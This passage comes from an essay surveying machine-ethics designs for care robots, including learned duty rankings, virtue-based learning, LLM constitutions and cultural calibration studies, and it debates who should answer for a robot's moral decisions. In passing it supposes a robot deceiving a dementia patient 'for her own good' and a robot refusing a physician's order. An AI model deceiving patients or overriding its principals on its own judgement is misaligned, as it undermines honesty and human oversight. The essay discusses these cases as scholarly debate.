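Dargasz's own design separates moral reasoning from reward. The robot begins with no moral rules. It learns rules of the form "this fact is a reason for that duty", along with an order of priority among them, from a "moral judge" who comments on particular cases. The process runs as follows:

1. The robot receives the morally relevant facts, such as that someone is on the bridge or in the water.
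2. It finds the rules that these facts trigger and works out which duties it cannot fulfil together.
3. It sets aside any rule that a higher-ranking rule defeats, and acts on the rest.
4. If the judge objects, the judge names the duty the robot neglected and the fact that supported it. The robot adds this as a new rule and ranks it above the rules it had just followed.

A duty can be a goal or a constraint. For a goal, such as rescuing someone, a separately trained neural network takes control of the robot. For a constraint, such as not pushing anyone off the bridge, another network predicts which moves would break it, and a filter blocks those moves while the robot continues with its delivery. Reward still trains these networks, but it no longer determines which duty comes first.

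Dargasz tested the design in a simulated grid world. The judge taught the robot to prioritise rescuing a drowning person over its duty not to push anyone off the bridge. In 1,000 test runs on a seven-by-seven map, the robot always delivered its package, and it carried out a rescue in all 631 runs in which somebody fell into the water. It pushed someone off the bridge in 44 runs, the same 44 in which it had detected a conflict between the two duties.

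These results show that the robot learned the priorities it was taught, but they provide little evidence about how it would learn from people, because the judge in the experiments was a program with fixed rules. Human judges hesitate, contradict themselves and disagree with each other. If a nurse corrected the robot for reporting the woman's missed dose and her daughter corrected it for keeping quiet, somebody would have to decide whose correction counted.

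Correct reasoning also did not guarantee correct behaviour. According to the judge, the robot should stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the network had learned only to avoid collisions. In another test, Dargasz trained the robot on a map where a person stood permanently on the left bridge, then moved the person to the right one. The robot pushed people off the bridge 438 times in 1,000 runs without detecting any conflict of duties. It still had its rule against pushing, but the network that predicted collisions had not been trained with anyone standing there. A care robot with a sound rule about secrets could fail in the same way if it didn't recognize that someone had told it a secret.

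A robot trained on combined moral and practical rewards adapted no better to change. In one comparison, it rescued people in all 877 runs in which somebody fell in. When the dangerous spot moved from the shore to a bridge, it rescued people in only 61 of 791 such runs. The reason-based robot also did badly after the same change, with 99 rescues in 396 runs, but Dargasz could repair it by retraining only the rescue network. The other robot needed complete retraining and an increase in its moral weight from 1.95 to 2.2. Dargasz notes that more varied training might have prevented such failures, so the comparison shows the reason-based robot's advantage in maintenance more than in moral judgement.

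The two designs also respond differently to risk. Suppose a reward-trained robot gains 10 for preventing a death and loses 1.05 for pushing someone. If waiting for the bridge to clear would raise the risk of drowning by p, the robot pushes when 10p is greater than 1.05. Its behaviour reverses as p goes from 0.10 to 0.11, a difference that Dargasz considers morally trivial. The reason-based robot avoids this reversal because it ignores p, but it would push a bystander into dangerous water even if waiting added a risk of only one in a thousand. Dargasz accepts that this insensitivity to results can be a serious limitation. Any agent that responds to risk must change its decision at some level of risk, and a sudden change at a debatable level seems better than no change at all.

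Case-by-case correction is attractive because nobody has to foresee the exceptions to a rule. For the woman with the tablets, a nurse could tell the robot that the woman's request for secrecy was a reason to say nothing, and the robot would rank that request above the reporting rule from then on. But it would also keep quiet when she showed signs of a stroke, until somebody corrected it again. The robot may learn each exception by making a mistake, so its designers would want to teach it the dangerous ones in simulation.

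The design also deals with ties, which the Bristol robot failed to handle when it wavered between two other robots. When the rules leave several acceptable sets of duties, the robot picks one at random. However, the published algorithm chooses again at every step, so the robot could still start toward one person and then turn back to the other. To prevent this, it would need to remember its choice.

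### Virtue as a learned disposition

Virtue ethics holds that people acquire character through practice, so it seems well suited to machines that learn. Stenseke made an early attempt in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (2022). In a tragedy of the commons, each individual gains by taking more from a shared resource, but everyone loses if they all do so. Stenseke gave simulated agents dispositions that changed with experience, and a reward representing *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for a flourishing life. The agents learned to deal with the cooperation problem.

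Stenseke's simulation shows that virtue ethics can guide a working program, which the survey of systems up to 2018 had given little reason to expect. But Stenseke had to define flourishing for the agents before they could pursue it. A different definition would give them a different character, so here too the designer makes much of the moral judgement by choosing the reward.

Ghasemi and Crowley propose a roadmap for taking this approach further. They describe a virtue as a habit in a program's policy that persists when the program's incentives, partners or surroundings change. A good test of this would be to train a robot to be honest, then reward dishonesty and see whether the robot stays honest.

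Ghasemi and Crowley's roadmap has four parts. Programs would learn partly by watching others who behave well, though imperfectly. They would keep a separate score for each value. Training would steer them toward a model of virtuous behaviour, and designers would draw on more ethical traditions, including Confucianism and Daoism. Ghasemi and Crowley also sketch a system that first filters out forbidden actions, then uses a "router" to choose between a virtuous policy and a utilitarian one. They ran no experiments. In the medication case, the router's choice might settle most of the moral question.

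The third part comes from earlier work on affinity-based reinforcement learning. Training maximizes E[R] − λL, where R is the ordinary reward, L measures how far the program's behaviour departs from the virtuous model, and λ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. In a simple simulated game, programs behaved more like the model as λ increased.

A small calculation raises a doubt about whether the result is a virtue. Suppose the model answers honestly 90% of the time, and a dishonest answer earns g points more than an honest one. If p is the chance that the robot answers honestly, and L is the mean squared difference between its probabilities and the model's, training maximizes

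(1 − p)g − λ(p − 0.9)².

The best value is p = 0.9 − g/(2λ), as long as this is not below zero. With λ set at 5, the robot is honest 80% of the time if dishonesty earns 1 extra point, 60% if it earns 3, and never if it earns 9. The method does make the robot more honest, but people don't usually call someone honest who lies whenever the gain is large enough. A larger λ would penalize dishonesty more heavily, though Ghasemi and Crowley expect a trade-off between virtue and competence at the task. The formula still reduces all moral guidance to a single reward, and they ask whether reinforcement learning can avoid this.

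### Language models and written constitutions

A language model learns from a huge amount of human writing by predicting how text continues, and developers then train it further on people's judgements of its answers. In a robot, software can give the model a description or picture of the scene and ask what to do, and other software turns the answer into movement. The model's moral judgement comes from its training and from any written principles it receives with the question. It can learn that people may be embarrassed to discuss their medicines in front of guests from the many times people have written about such things, so nobody has to supply that fact separately.

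Google DeepMind's researchers call a set of such principles a robot constitution. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet and colleagues (2025) used software to draft rules from pictures of real scenes and hospital injury reports, and then to amend the rules to make them more nuanced. On ASIMOV, the set of tests they published with the method, the best generated constitution led to answers that matched human judgements 84.3% of the time, a higher rate than with human-written constitutions or with none. They also demonstrated a robot that rejected actions its constitution forbade, but the 84.3% comes from questions about text and images, not from a robot's conduct over a day's work.

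Google DeepMind followed this with ASIMOV-2.0, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). It adds generated videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe, to test whether a model detects the danger in time. Both versions mainly cover physical safety, on which people agree more than they do on questions about secrets between mothers and daughters.

Stenseke objects that a robot's rules lack the judges who interpret human law. A constitution partly meets this objection, because a language model can apply a phrase such as "serious danger" to cases its author never imagined. But the same machine interprets the rules and acts on them, and nobody else reviews its interpretation before it acts. The model may also fail to follow its constitution, as the planners in Han and colleagues' household tests often failed to follow instructions about values.

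### Who gets help first

In a larger study, *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) tested whether language models in the role of a robot adapt their priorities to the people they serve. They wrote nine situations in care, education and public services in which a robot must choose which side to help first. Three set a larger group against a smaller one, three a younger person against an older one, and three a person of higher status against one of lower status. In one, a child and a grandparent are both in distress.

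Ng and Kasneci put these questions to four models in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, using four styles of prompt and repeating each version 100 times. The resulting 57,600 decisions were all choices between two written options, and the study involved no robots.

The comparison data came from the Moral Machine experiment, in which about 2.3 million people around the world judged whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. People in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico all tended to favour larger groups, the young and those of higher status, but to different degrees. Each preference was scored from 0 for the weakest among 117 countries to 1 for the strongest. The United States scored 0.68 for sparing the larger group, while Japan had the weakest preference and scored 0.

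The main measure checks whether a model ranks the countries in the same order. Suppose the model helps the larger group first in 95 of 100 American runs and 80 of 100 Japanese runs. This pair agrees with the survey. If the numbers were the other way round, it would disagree, and equal numbers would be a tie. The measure is

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / all pairs,

which runs from −1 to 1. Over 864 pairs, τ was only 0.086. Mistral Large did best with 0.315, and DeepSeek R1 did worst with −0.051.

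In just over half of the combinations of model, situation, language and prompt, the model gave the same answer all 100 times. The preference for the larger group was especially rigid. In 83% of GPT-4o's results on that choice, its answers did not reflect the differences between countries. Models may be applying a simple "help the most people" rule. That rule would be easy to defend in an evacuation, but it could repeatedly leave the one patient in a small group until last.

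Ng and Kasneci report that the models were calibrated nearly twice as well for the Western-language settings as for the Chinese and Japanese ones. They count calibration as good only when a model follows the order of the countries and also favours the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status at least half of the time. Most of the gap disappears when cases in which a model followed the order but usually chose the other side are also counted.

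| Setting | Good calibration | All cases that followed the order |
|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 31% | 39% |
| Mexico, Spanish | 32% | 40% |
| China, Chinese | 19% | 37% |
| Japan, Japanese | 17% | 44% |

Some of the Western success also came from rigidity. As Ng and Kasneci themselves note, a model that always helped the larger group in English could count as adapted to the United States simply because its answers in other languages varied more.

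Their evidence that the choice of model matters is stronger. In the English questions about status, DeepSeek R1 helped the higher-status person first about 3% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite about 90%. GPT-4o often put a homeless patient ahead of a chief executive in a rehabilitation clinic, but put a celebrity ahead of an ordinary traveller at a ticket desk. A hospital could therefore change who waits for help by buying one robot instead of another, without anyone having decided to make that change.

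Written instructions had mixed effects. Telling the model which country it was in made no overall difference, and also asking it to reason step by step reduced τ to −0.079. Giving it examples of local tendencies raised τ to 0.319. Since those examples described the same tendencies that the test measured, the improvement partly shows that models can use information given in the prompt, though GPT-4o did not improve.

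τ is not a measure of moral quality, mainly because a robot that copied a country's preference for high-status people more faithfully would not be fairer. Ng and Kasneci say that their survey figures describe populations and don't prescribe what a robot should do. A preference about whom a car should spare also may not carry over to whom a robot should help first, and they had no data to check this. They used only one situation for each combination of choice and setting, always listed the same side first, and used models from 2024 and early 2025.

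### Does the wording change the verdict?

A robot that judged well on average could still treat similar people differently because they used different words. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether three fairly small language models contradicted themselves about the same situation. They wrote four situations and asked about each in three ways from a deontological, a utilitarian and a virtue-based point of view. Software and human annotators translated the answers into logical statements and checked each pair of answers for conflicts.

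The study's headline contradiction rate of up to 78% comes from a single situation, in which someone tells a dying mother with dementia that her late husband is at the grocery store. Under the deontological prompts, 7 of 9 pairs of answers about this situation conflicted. The individual results for the whole study add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%.

| Point of view | Conflicting pairs | Share |
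|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 9 of 36 | 25% |
| Utilitarian | 7 of 36 | 19% |
| Virtue-based | 3 of 36 | 8% |

Even the lower figure may overstate the problem. One question about the dying mother presented lying as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, while another presented telling the truth as a failure to protect her from harm. Both mention duties, but they ask about different acts and emphasize different duties, so a careful person might answer them differently without being inconsistent.

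The definition of a conflict was strict as well. In one example, a model first said that the right choice depended on motives and consequences, and later that it depended on weighing honesty against harm and considering long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues treated these statements as inconsistent because they did not fully align, but many people would see them as two ways of putting much the same view.

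Still, the study identifies a real risk that a care robot will respond to how confidently a patient words a request rather than to what the patient wants. The woman might say "Don't tell my daughter", while a more anxious patient might say "I suppose she'll have to know, won't she?" The experiment used isolated written questions, so it doesn't show how often a robot would make this mistake in a conversation, where it could ask what the patient meant.

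### Judgement in groups

One apparent safeguard is to have several models discuss a decision before a robot acts. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, found that discussion can change the judgement as well as check it. They tested six models on written moral dilemmas, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The copies discussed each dilemma for six rounds, tried to reach a shared view, and rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to harm someone for a greater benefit.

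In personal dilemmas, where the agent harms someone directly, such as by pushing one person to save five, models rated the harm as more acceptable in groups than alone. The effect was 0.594 in log-odds, so the odds of a rating above any given point were about 1.8 times as high in a group. For example, if 30% of a model's solitary ratings were 5 or higher, about 44% of its ratings in a group would be. All six models showed this shift, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting a danger with a switch.

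Human groups also become more utilitarian, and one earlier study attributed this to greater attention to results. The cause in language models is less clear. Keshmirian and colleagues report that, taken together, the models became more impartial between people. But their table of separate models shows no significant increase in impartiality for any of the six, while five became more willing to accept harm as a means to a good end. The difference matters for a patient, because a more impartial robot might stop favouring the daughter who complains most, while one more willing to use harm might override her mother sooner.

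A utilitarian could welcome the shift, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. But a manufacturer can't test one copy of a model and assume that three copies will produce the same verdict. The experiment measured ratings of written dilemmas, not decisions by robots, and it didn't test groups that included humans or different models. A nurse who could veto the result would probably be a better safeguard than another copy of the same program.

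### What can people check?

Learned systems improve most on programmed theories at recognizing things that nobody listed in advance, which is where those theories were weakest. A language model can recognize a polite excuse, a nurse out of uniform or an unusual kind of harm. However, language models are harder to inspect, because nobody can find a readable rule like MedEthEx's among the billions of numbers inside one. The model can explain its decision fluently, but it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation may not describe what led to the decision.

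Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, concludes that older standards for artificial moral agents no longer suit such systems, because they relied on people being able to examine a machine's reasoning. He proposes ten functional criteria, based on how a system performs: moral concordance, context sensitivity, normative integrity, metaethical awareness, system resilience, trustworthiness, corrigibility (people can correct the system), partial transparency, functional autonomy and moral imagination. He illustrates them with imagined situations involving a self-driving bus.

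This is a reasonable approach, since people also judge one another largely by conduct and can't inspect each other's brains. But some of the criteria are in tension. Context sensitivity requires a robot to change its behaviour when the situation changes, while normative integrity requires it to hold to its principles. An examiner testing both has to know which changes matter morally. A care robot should respond to whether a visitor is the woman's nurse but not to how expensive the visitor's coat is. Those cases are easy, but whether the robot should respond to the country it is in, as Ng and Kasneci suppose in their comparison, is a moral question that an examiner can't answer using the criteria.

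Testing also has a statistical limit. If a robot handles 300 varied refusals without a serious mistake, an examiner can be 95% confident that its true rate of such mistakes is below about 1%. For a robot that gives four reminders a day, a rate of 1% would still mean about 15 mistakes a year. This estimate holds only if the test cases resemble what happens in the woman's home and the manufacturer doesn't update the model after the test.

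A designer could recover some of the lost transparency by combining a language model with a short list of ranked reasons like Dargasz's. The model would report the relevant facts, such as that the woman has asked for secrecy and doesn't seem confused, and the list would determine how the robot responds to them. Her daughter or a nurse could read the list and object to it before the robot arrived. The robot would still depend on the model to detect a whispered request.

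## What it means to leave a moral decision to a robot

A daughter or a nurse can read a robot's ranked reasons before it arrives and object to them, but the robot will apply them when neither is in the room. Leaving someone a moral decision gives them three things: the work of perceiving and judging the case, the authority to decide, and the duty to answer for the result. One person often has all three. A good nurse who hears the woman refuse her tablet works out what the refusal means, decides what to do, and explains herself if the daughter complains. A robot can have one of the three without the others.

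### Judging, deciding and answering

Corti, an AI system for emergency calls, estimates the risk of a heart attack from the caller's breathing and speech. This estimate is only part of the judgement. As van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out, the human operator still makes the decision and holds all the responsibility for it. A care robot could work in the same way, by telling a nurse that the woman has refused her tablet, seems to understand the risk and doesn't want her daughter to know.

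A robot can also decide without judging. If it chose at random between calling the daughter and keeping quiet, its choice would settle whether she found out, even though the robot had assessed nothing. The robot would have the power to decide, but it would have the authority only if someone entitled to make the decision had delegated it. The daughter can't authorize a robot to reveal her mother's secret if she has no right to the information herself.

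People already share responsibility for moral decisions. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019) describes a case from research by Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, in which a chief physician orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient. The nurse knows the patient could manage without the drug and refuses out of concern for the patient's autonomy. The physician has the formal authority, but the nurse has judged the case and will have to answer for disobeying. If a robot refused the same order, the physician could only complain to its suppliers.

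The table shows three ways to divide the burden when the woman refuses her tablet.

| Arrangement | Who judges the refusal | Who decides | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot describes the refusal to a nurse, who chooses what to do | Robot and nurse | Nurse | Nurse, and the manufacturer if the description was misleading |
| Robot reports every dose missed by noon | Nobody at the time | Whoever set the rule | Whoever set the rule |
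| Robot weighs the refusal and acts on its own verdict | Robot | Robot | Unclear |

The first arrangement may not work as the table suggests. If a nurse receives 60 such messages in a shift and spends a minute on each, reading them takes an hour that she may not have. She may start approving the robot's suggestions without reading them, and then the robot in effect decides while she is still responsible for the result.

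### An argument against handing over the burden

One argument against leaving moral decisions to robots has four premises:

1. A robot with a moral theory must settle morally charged cases itself.
2. Settling them well takes perception, judgement and the ability to answer for the choice.
3. Calculating outcomes or following rules does not supply these.
4. People should not leave decisions to anything that lacks them.

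It follows that people should not leave morally charged cases to robots that calculate outcomes or follow rules. If the argument succeeds, it favours designs such as Virtuous Robotics, in which the robot helps the user choose. Each of the four premises is partly true but needs qualifying.

### When a robot must decide for itself

A machine can have a moral theory without settling cases itself. MedEthEx, for example, applied a theory of duties but only advised a health worker. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. In theirs, Susan and Michael Anderson say they would keep humans involved when people disagree about the ethics.

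Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reserve the term "artificial moral agent" for machines that act on their own ethical judgements without human input at the time. The first premise is true of every machine that fits this definition, but the definition doesn't show that anyone needs to build one. Formosa and Ryan's main example is a driverless car that must brake or swerve before any person could intervene. The woman's tablet is much less urgent, because a nurse can usually ring back within an hour and a missed dose can usually wait that long. A stroke is urgent, but few people would object to a robot calling an ambulance.

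Designers can also let a robot make only some decisions. Adam Poulsen suggests an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering and speed, then locks the controls if the user is about to hit something. The wheelchair decides how much independence to allow, but safety always comes first. Similarly, a care robot could decide when to repeat a reminder without being able to contact relatives.

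### Acting for the right reasons

The second premise sets a high standard for a good moral decision. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser defend a similar standard in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), a paper about autonomous weapons. They first argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, because even applying a rule takes sensitivity and imagination. They note that philosophers from several traditions, including Mill, Ross and modern rule-consequentialists, accept this.

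Their other objection is that even a machine that always made the same decisions as a good person wouldn't act for the right reasons. A sociopathic soldier might kill only legitimate targets without caring about the moral reasons for sparing anyone else. Another soldier might kill only legitimate targets, but from racist motives. Most people would be uneasy about sending either to war, and Purves and colleagues think the same unease is appropriate for autonomous weapons. On the accounts of reasons they consider, acting for a reason involves something like believing that a fact counts in favour of the act, or being struck by the fact's importance. They deny that machines can have such attitudes.

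They present this as a strong reason against such weapons, but say other reasons can outweigh it, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also apply it only to decisions about life and death, and hope that it doesn't count against driverless cars.

The objection has some force in the medication case. Suppose one nurse keeps the woman's secret out of respect for her, and another keeps it because writing a report is a nuisance. Both do what she asked, but she would probably be hurt to learn the second nurse's reason. A robot has neither motive. It is more like the lock on a diary, which protects the owner's privacy without respecting her. People don't fault a lock for that, but the sociopath disturbs them partly because they expect a human being to care.

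Motives also matter in practice, because a nurse who keeps the secret out of respect is likely to notice when keeping it no longer helps the woman, such as when she becomes confused. Designers would have to test whether a robot can detect this too. Acting for the right reasons therefore seems essential to friendship and moral credit, but less clearly essential to making a good decision about a tablet.

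Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, deny that machines can act morally at all. They follow Aristotle in holding that moral agents perform voluntary acts, which originate in the agent's own will and in knowledge of what the agent is doing. They judge such an act by its object, the agent's intention, and the circumstances. By this standard, a politician who gives money to the poor for publicity does something different from one who wants to help, even if the poor receive the same amount. They argue that a machine can choose the means to a goal but cannot choose the goal itself.

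This is a clear account of what robots lack, but its emphasis on choosing goals creates a difficulty. Sison and Redín treat human flourishing as the final end of everything people do, and as a first principle that nobody can prove. Humans don't seem to choose that end either. Sison and Redín can answer that people understand and want the end they pursue, while a machine does neither. That is a better way to distinguish people from machines, but it makes their case depend more on understanding and desire than on who set the goal.

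The Andersons reject the idea that a machine needs feelings of its own to behave ethically. They argue that people get carried away by their feelings and do wrong, so it is better to follow a sound principle. But they still require a robot to recognize the feelings of the people around it. In the medication case, the robot would have to detect that the woman is ashamed as well as stubborn.

### What calculation and rules leave out

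The third premise was a fair description of the early designs, which left much of the perceiving and judging to people. It is weaker now because machines that learn can recognize many social facts that nobody programmed into them, though not reliably.

Ben Byford, one of Poulsen's co-authors, compares moral machines with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in written conversation. He argues that if people care only about a machine's behaviour, it makes little difference whether they call it moral. This view is reasonable for the work of judging. If a robot described the woman's refusals as accurately as an experienced nurse would, her doctor could use the descriptions without deciding whether the robot understood them.

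Answering for a decision is different because it takes more than the right words. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots should be able to interpret human expressions of blame and respond to them properly. A care robot could do this too, for example by lowering the priority of its reporting rule if the woman said, "You had no right to tell her". That would make the robot easier to correct, but the woman might also want someone to admit the wrong and give something up to make amends. A robot can produce the kind of apology that Malle and Scheutz include in moral competence, but it gives up nothing in doing so. Better judgement would not change this, so the premise still holds for answerability even though machines have become better at perceiving and judging.

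### The responsibility gap

The fourth premise is that people should not leave decisions to anything that lacks these abilities. Much of its support comes from a worry that the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004. This gap arises when a machine does harm and nobody meets the usual conditions for being responsible. Luthra (2018), in *How do we Develop Ethically Aware AI?*, describes how computers make three of these conditions harder to meet: control over the outcome, enough knowledge to foresee it, and freedom to act otherwise.

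Suppose a robot trained on thousands of refusals mistakes something the woman says for permission and tells her daughter about the tablet. So many engineers, trainers and managers shaped the robot that no single person controlled what it did, and none of them could have predicted this mistake. The nurse on duty might have stopped the robot from telling the daughter, but the software gave her no way to do so.

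The roboticist Noel Sharkey concludes that using a weapon without a clear chain of accountability "is not a moral option". Amanda Sharkey, also a roboticist, has applied a similar concern to robots in care and policing. In a 2017 paper, she argues that robots lack moral agency, so humans must remain responsible. According to Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, she also objects to calling machines "ethical" and wants people to build safe ones instead. Her position has the advantage of closing the accountability gap by design, so if a nurse decides whether to tell the daughter, the woman knows whom to confront.

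Formosa and Ryan regard the gap as a practical problem that regulation or convention can solve. They discuss a proposal to make all users of driverless cars pay a tax or buy insurance that covers the risks they impose on others. They also compare a robot's owner to a dog's owner, who can be legally and even morally responsible for what the dog does even without fully controlling it. They acknowledge that such schemes may leave a "retribution gap", because some victims want to see a particular person punished.

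The gap is narrower than it first appears, because a company can foresee a rate of mistakes without foreseeing each one. A manufacturer that knows its robots mishandle 1% of refusals can't predict whose secrets they will reveal, but it knows they will reveal some. It can be held responsible for choosing to sell them anyway. Insurance is a less adequate remedy in the medication case than after a car crash, because money can pay to treat a broken hip but can't make the daughter forget what she heard.

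Sison and Redín question whether there is a responsibility gap, since a machine can do nothing outside its algorithm. That doesn't rule out a gap, because the numbers inside a trained network may determine what it will do without anybody knowing what that is, and foresight was one of the conditions for responsibility. Their example of a person who rides in the back seat of a driverless car on a busy highway, against the maker's advice, is more convincing. If the car crashes, the rider is responsible because he voluntarily did something that led to the crash, even though he didn't want one. A daughter who switched off her mother's privacy settings might be responsible for a leak in much the same way.

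The premise is also too broad. A hospital might hold a lottery to distribute a scarce drug. The lottery can't perceive, judge or answer to the patients who lose, yet many people would consider it fair, because the hospital chose it for good reasons and answers for the choice. A more plausible premise is that people shouldn't leave a serious decision to something that can't answer for it unless somebody else will. This version allows some robots to decide, but it rules out the last arrangement in the table until someone accepts responsibility for the results.

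### Seven reasons for building moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask why anyone should build artificial moral agents, rather than arguing that machines are unfit to decide. They reject seven reasons that machine ethicists give for building them. Formosa and Ryan defend all seven to some degree. They mostly discuss machines without consciousness, to which Tonkens's objection about enslaving free beings does not apply. Sison and Redín reply to both papers.

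**Inevitability.** Scheutz writes that any ordinary situation can become morally charged if a machine's action or inaction might harm someone. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that an internet-connected kettle can harm its owner by leaking her data, so by this argument even kettles would need moral reasoning. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in such situations all day, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Formosa and Ryan answer that some machines, such as driverless cars, need moral reasoning even if kettles don't. Sison and Redín respond that these cars will face moral choices only if people decide to put them on the road, and that people could prohibit them. They are right that this isn't inevitable, and inevitability would be a poor reason anyway, since people sometimes have good reason to resist or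 delay what they can't prevent.

**Preventing harm.** Van Wynsberghe and Robbins see no reason to treat robots differently from lawn mowers, which have guards, or lifts, which have door sensors. Formosa and Ryan describe three kinds of situation in which such safety features are not enough: doing nothing would allow harm, one person's safety conflicts with another's, or safety conflicts with a different value. In their example of the last, a patient refuses medicine, and a robot designed only for safety might try to make her take it every time. This is a good objection to relying on safety alone, but Formosa and Ryan add that a machine needs to make the judgement only when handing it to a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. Under that condition, it would often be better for the robot in their example to call a nurse.

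Some machine ethicists argue that robots will become too complex for engineers to predict, so they will need moral competence to govern themselves. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such machines operate. Robbins later called a version of this "envelopment" and gave the example of a dishwasher, which works inside a box where it can't hit anyone. Formosa and Ryan reply that enveloping driverless cars would require special roads without pedestrians, and would leave people at risk from human drivers everywhere else. For medicine reminders, the envelope can be something as cheap as the vibrating wristband.

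Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that people rely on objects rather than trust them, because a broken object can disappoint people but not betray them. They also find it inconsistent to defend moral machines as both unpredictable and trustworthy. Formosa and Ryan think that people can trust a machine because it is predictable or because they understand the values it acts on. They concede that moral reasoning may reduce trust, since a robot might deceive a patient with dementia for her own good. Sison and Redín conclude that trust is a weak reason for or against moral machines because it can support either side, and Formosa and Ryan in effect agree. The patient might well confide more in a robot that always kept her secrets than in one that weighed them against her health.

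A machine with moral reasoning could refuse to help people do wrong. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what it should count as wrong. A car with a built-in breath test won't start for a woman who has been drinking, even if she is fleeing a violent partner. They also ask whether a robot should bring an elderly person a fourth glass of wine. Formosa and Ryan reply that a car without moral reasoning can't consider the woman's danger, and that a relative would usually fetch the wine out of respect for the person's choice. Their point about the car is fair, but a simpler design, such as an emergency button that starts the car and alerts the police, might work better. The woman would then make the decision herself and could explain it afterwards.

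Robots might make better moral decisions than people because they might be more impartial and consistent, and they don't get tired. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that nobody can call a machine morally better without a standard, and that people who hand over their moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan reply that a driver has no time to think before a crash, while a car could at least take moral considerations into account. They find it perverse to refuse better decisions so that people can go on making worse ones, and suggest that people could practise in other relationships, or through literature and video games. Sison and Redín doubt that all such practice is equivalent. That seems right for families. If a robot always handles a mother's missed doses of medicine, her daughter may never learn how to ask her about them, and a video game is unlikely to teach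 her.

One argument for building moral machines is that programming ethical theories could help people understand morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins expect it to reveal little about how people actually reason, since emotion and circumstance influence them so much. Formosa and Ryan cite MedEthEx, whose designers say that it produced a principle nobody had stated before. Sison and Redín accept that people might learn something this way but say they could learn it by other means. Singh's discovery that Kant's test needs a restriction on maxims also supports the research. These examples are a reason to build moral machines in a laboratory, but not to sell them. Winfield takes almost the same position in his reply with Poulsen and colleagues, supporting the science but doubting the wisdom of using such machines in the real world.

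Van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose a moratorium on the sale of robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Winfield considered this premature in 2019 because the only explicitly ethical machines were a few laboratory prototypes. Robots have since begun to consult language models, which can produce a moral verdict on request whether or not the manufacturer advertises the ability. A ban that depended on manufacturers' claims would therefore miss many of the relevant machines. Formosa and Ryan instead recommend deciding context by context, which suits the variety of robots better but leaves most of the work to whoever assesses each context.

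### The decision moves to the designer

A robot among people acts in morally charged situations whether or not it can reason about them, which is a serious difficulty for both the moratorium and the four-premise argument. Fabio Fossa, writing with Poulsen and colleagues, argues that if a task requires some moral agency from a person, giving it to an autonomous machine also gives the machine a moral role. People can ban the machine, ignore the moral side of the task, make the machine stop whenever a moral question arises, or build some moral sensitivity into it. Fossa thinks that stopping would make the machine less appealing, and that it is naive to expect purely moral considerations to determine what people automate. He prefers building in moral sensitivity, though he accepts that it may prove impossible.

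Fossa's argument explains what is wrong with the comparison to a therapy dog. The dog comforts people but doesn't send messages to their relatives. A robot that can report missed doses will either report the woman's or not. If it has no moral reasoning, it follows a rule such as "report every missed dose", which somebody wrote before she refused anything. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor, says that the rules in today's care robots connect facts to actions, and that only the programmers use the ethical principles behind those rules. Withholding moral reasoning from the robot therefore moves the decision to the designer.

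In some respects the designer is a better person to make the decision. She can take months over it, consult patients and nurses, publish the rule, and answer for it later. But she knows nothing about this woman, her daughter, or why the woman refused the tablet. Her rule also applies in every household that has the robot. Suppose there are 10,000 of these households, each has one refusal a year with a request for secrecy, and the rule gives the wrong result in 10% of these cases. One decision at a design meeting then leads to 1,000 wrong results a year. A hundred nurses might make as many mistakes between them, but they would make different ones, and some would notice and change what they did.

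A defender of the four-premise argument can accept all this and still deny that the robot should decide. Fossa shows that somebody has to think morally about the robot's behaviour, but not that the robot must do it. The decision can also go to someone available when the case arises. As Sison and Redín point out, the law could require humans to stay involved. Stopping to ask a person would make a driverless car nearly useless, but it is little trouble when the question is whether to mention one blood pressure tablet.

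Even if the robot asks a person, its designer must still choose whom it asks, how long it waits and what it does if nobody replies. If nurses answered 95% of the calls from those 10,000 households in time, the robots would still follow their default in the other 500 cases each year. Moral reasoning in the robot could be most useful in these cases. A robot that could tell a calm refusal from the first signs of a stroke would probably do less harm than one that treated every unanswered call alike. The manufacturer could still ensure that a person was accountable for the results by giving the woman the name of someone who could inspect the robot's records, hear her complaint and change its rules.

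## Leaving the moral decision with the user

Most of those calls would be unnecessary if the robot left the decision with the woman, since she is always present when she refuses a tablet. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Eduardo Sandoval, Omar Mubin, Mohammad Obaid and Mari Velonaki recommend roughly this approach. They coined the name Virtuous Robotics for designs that help people develop morally, in contrast to designs that follow consequentialism or deontology.

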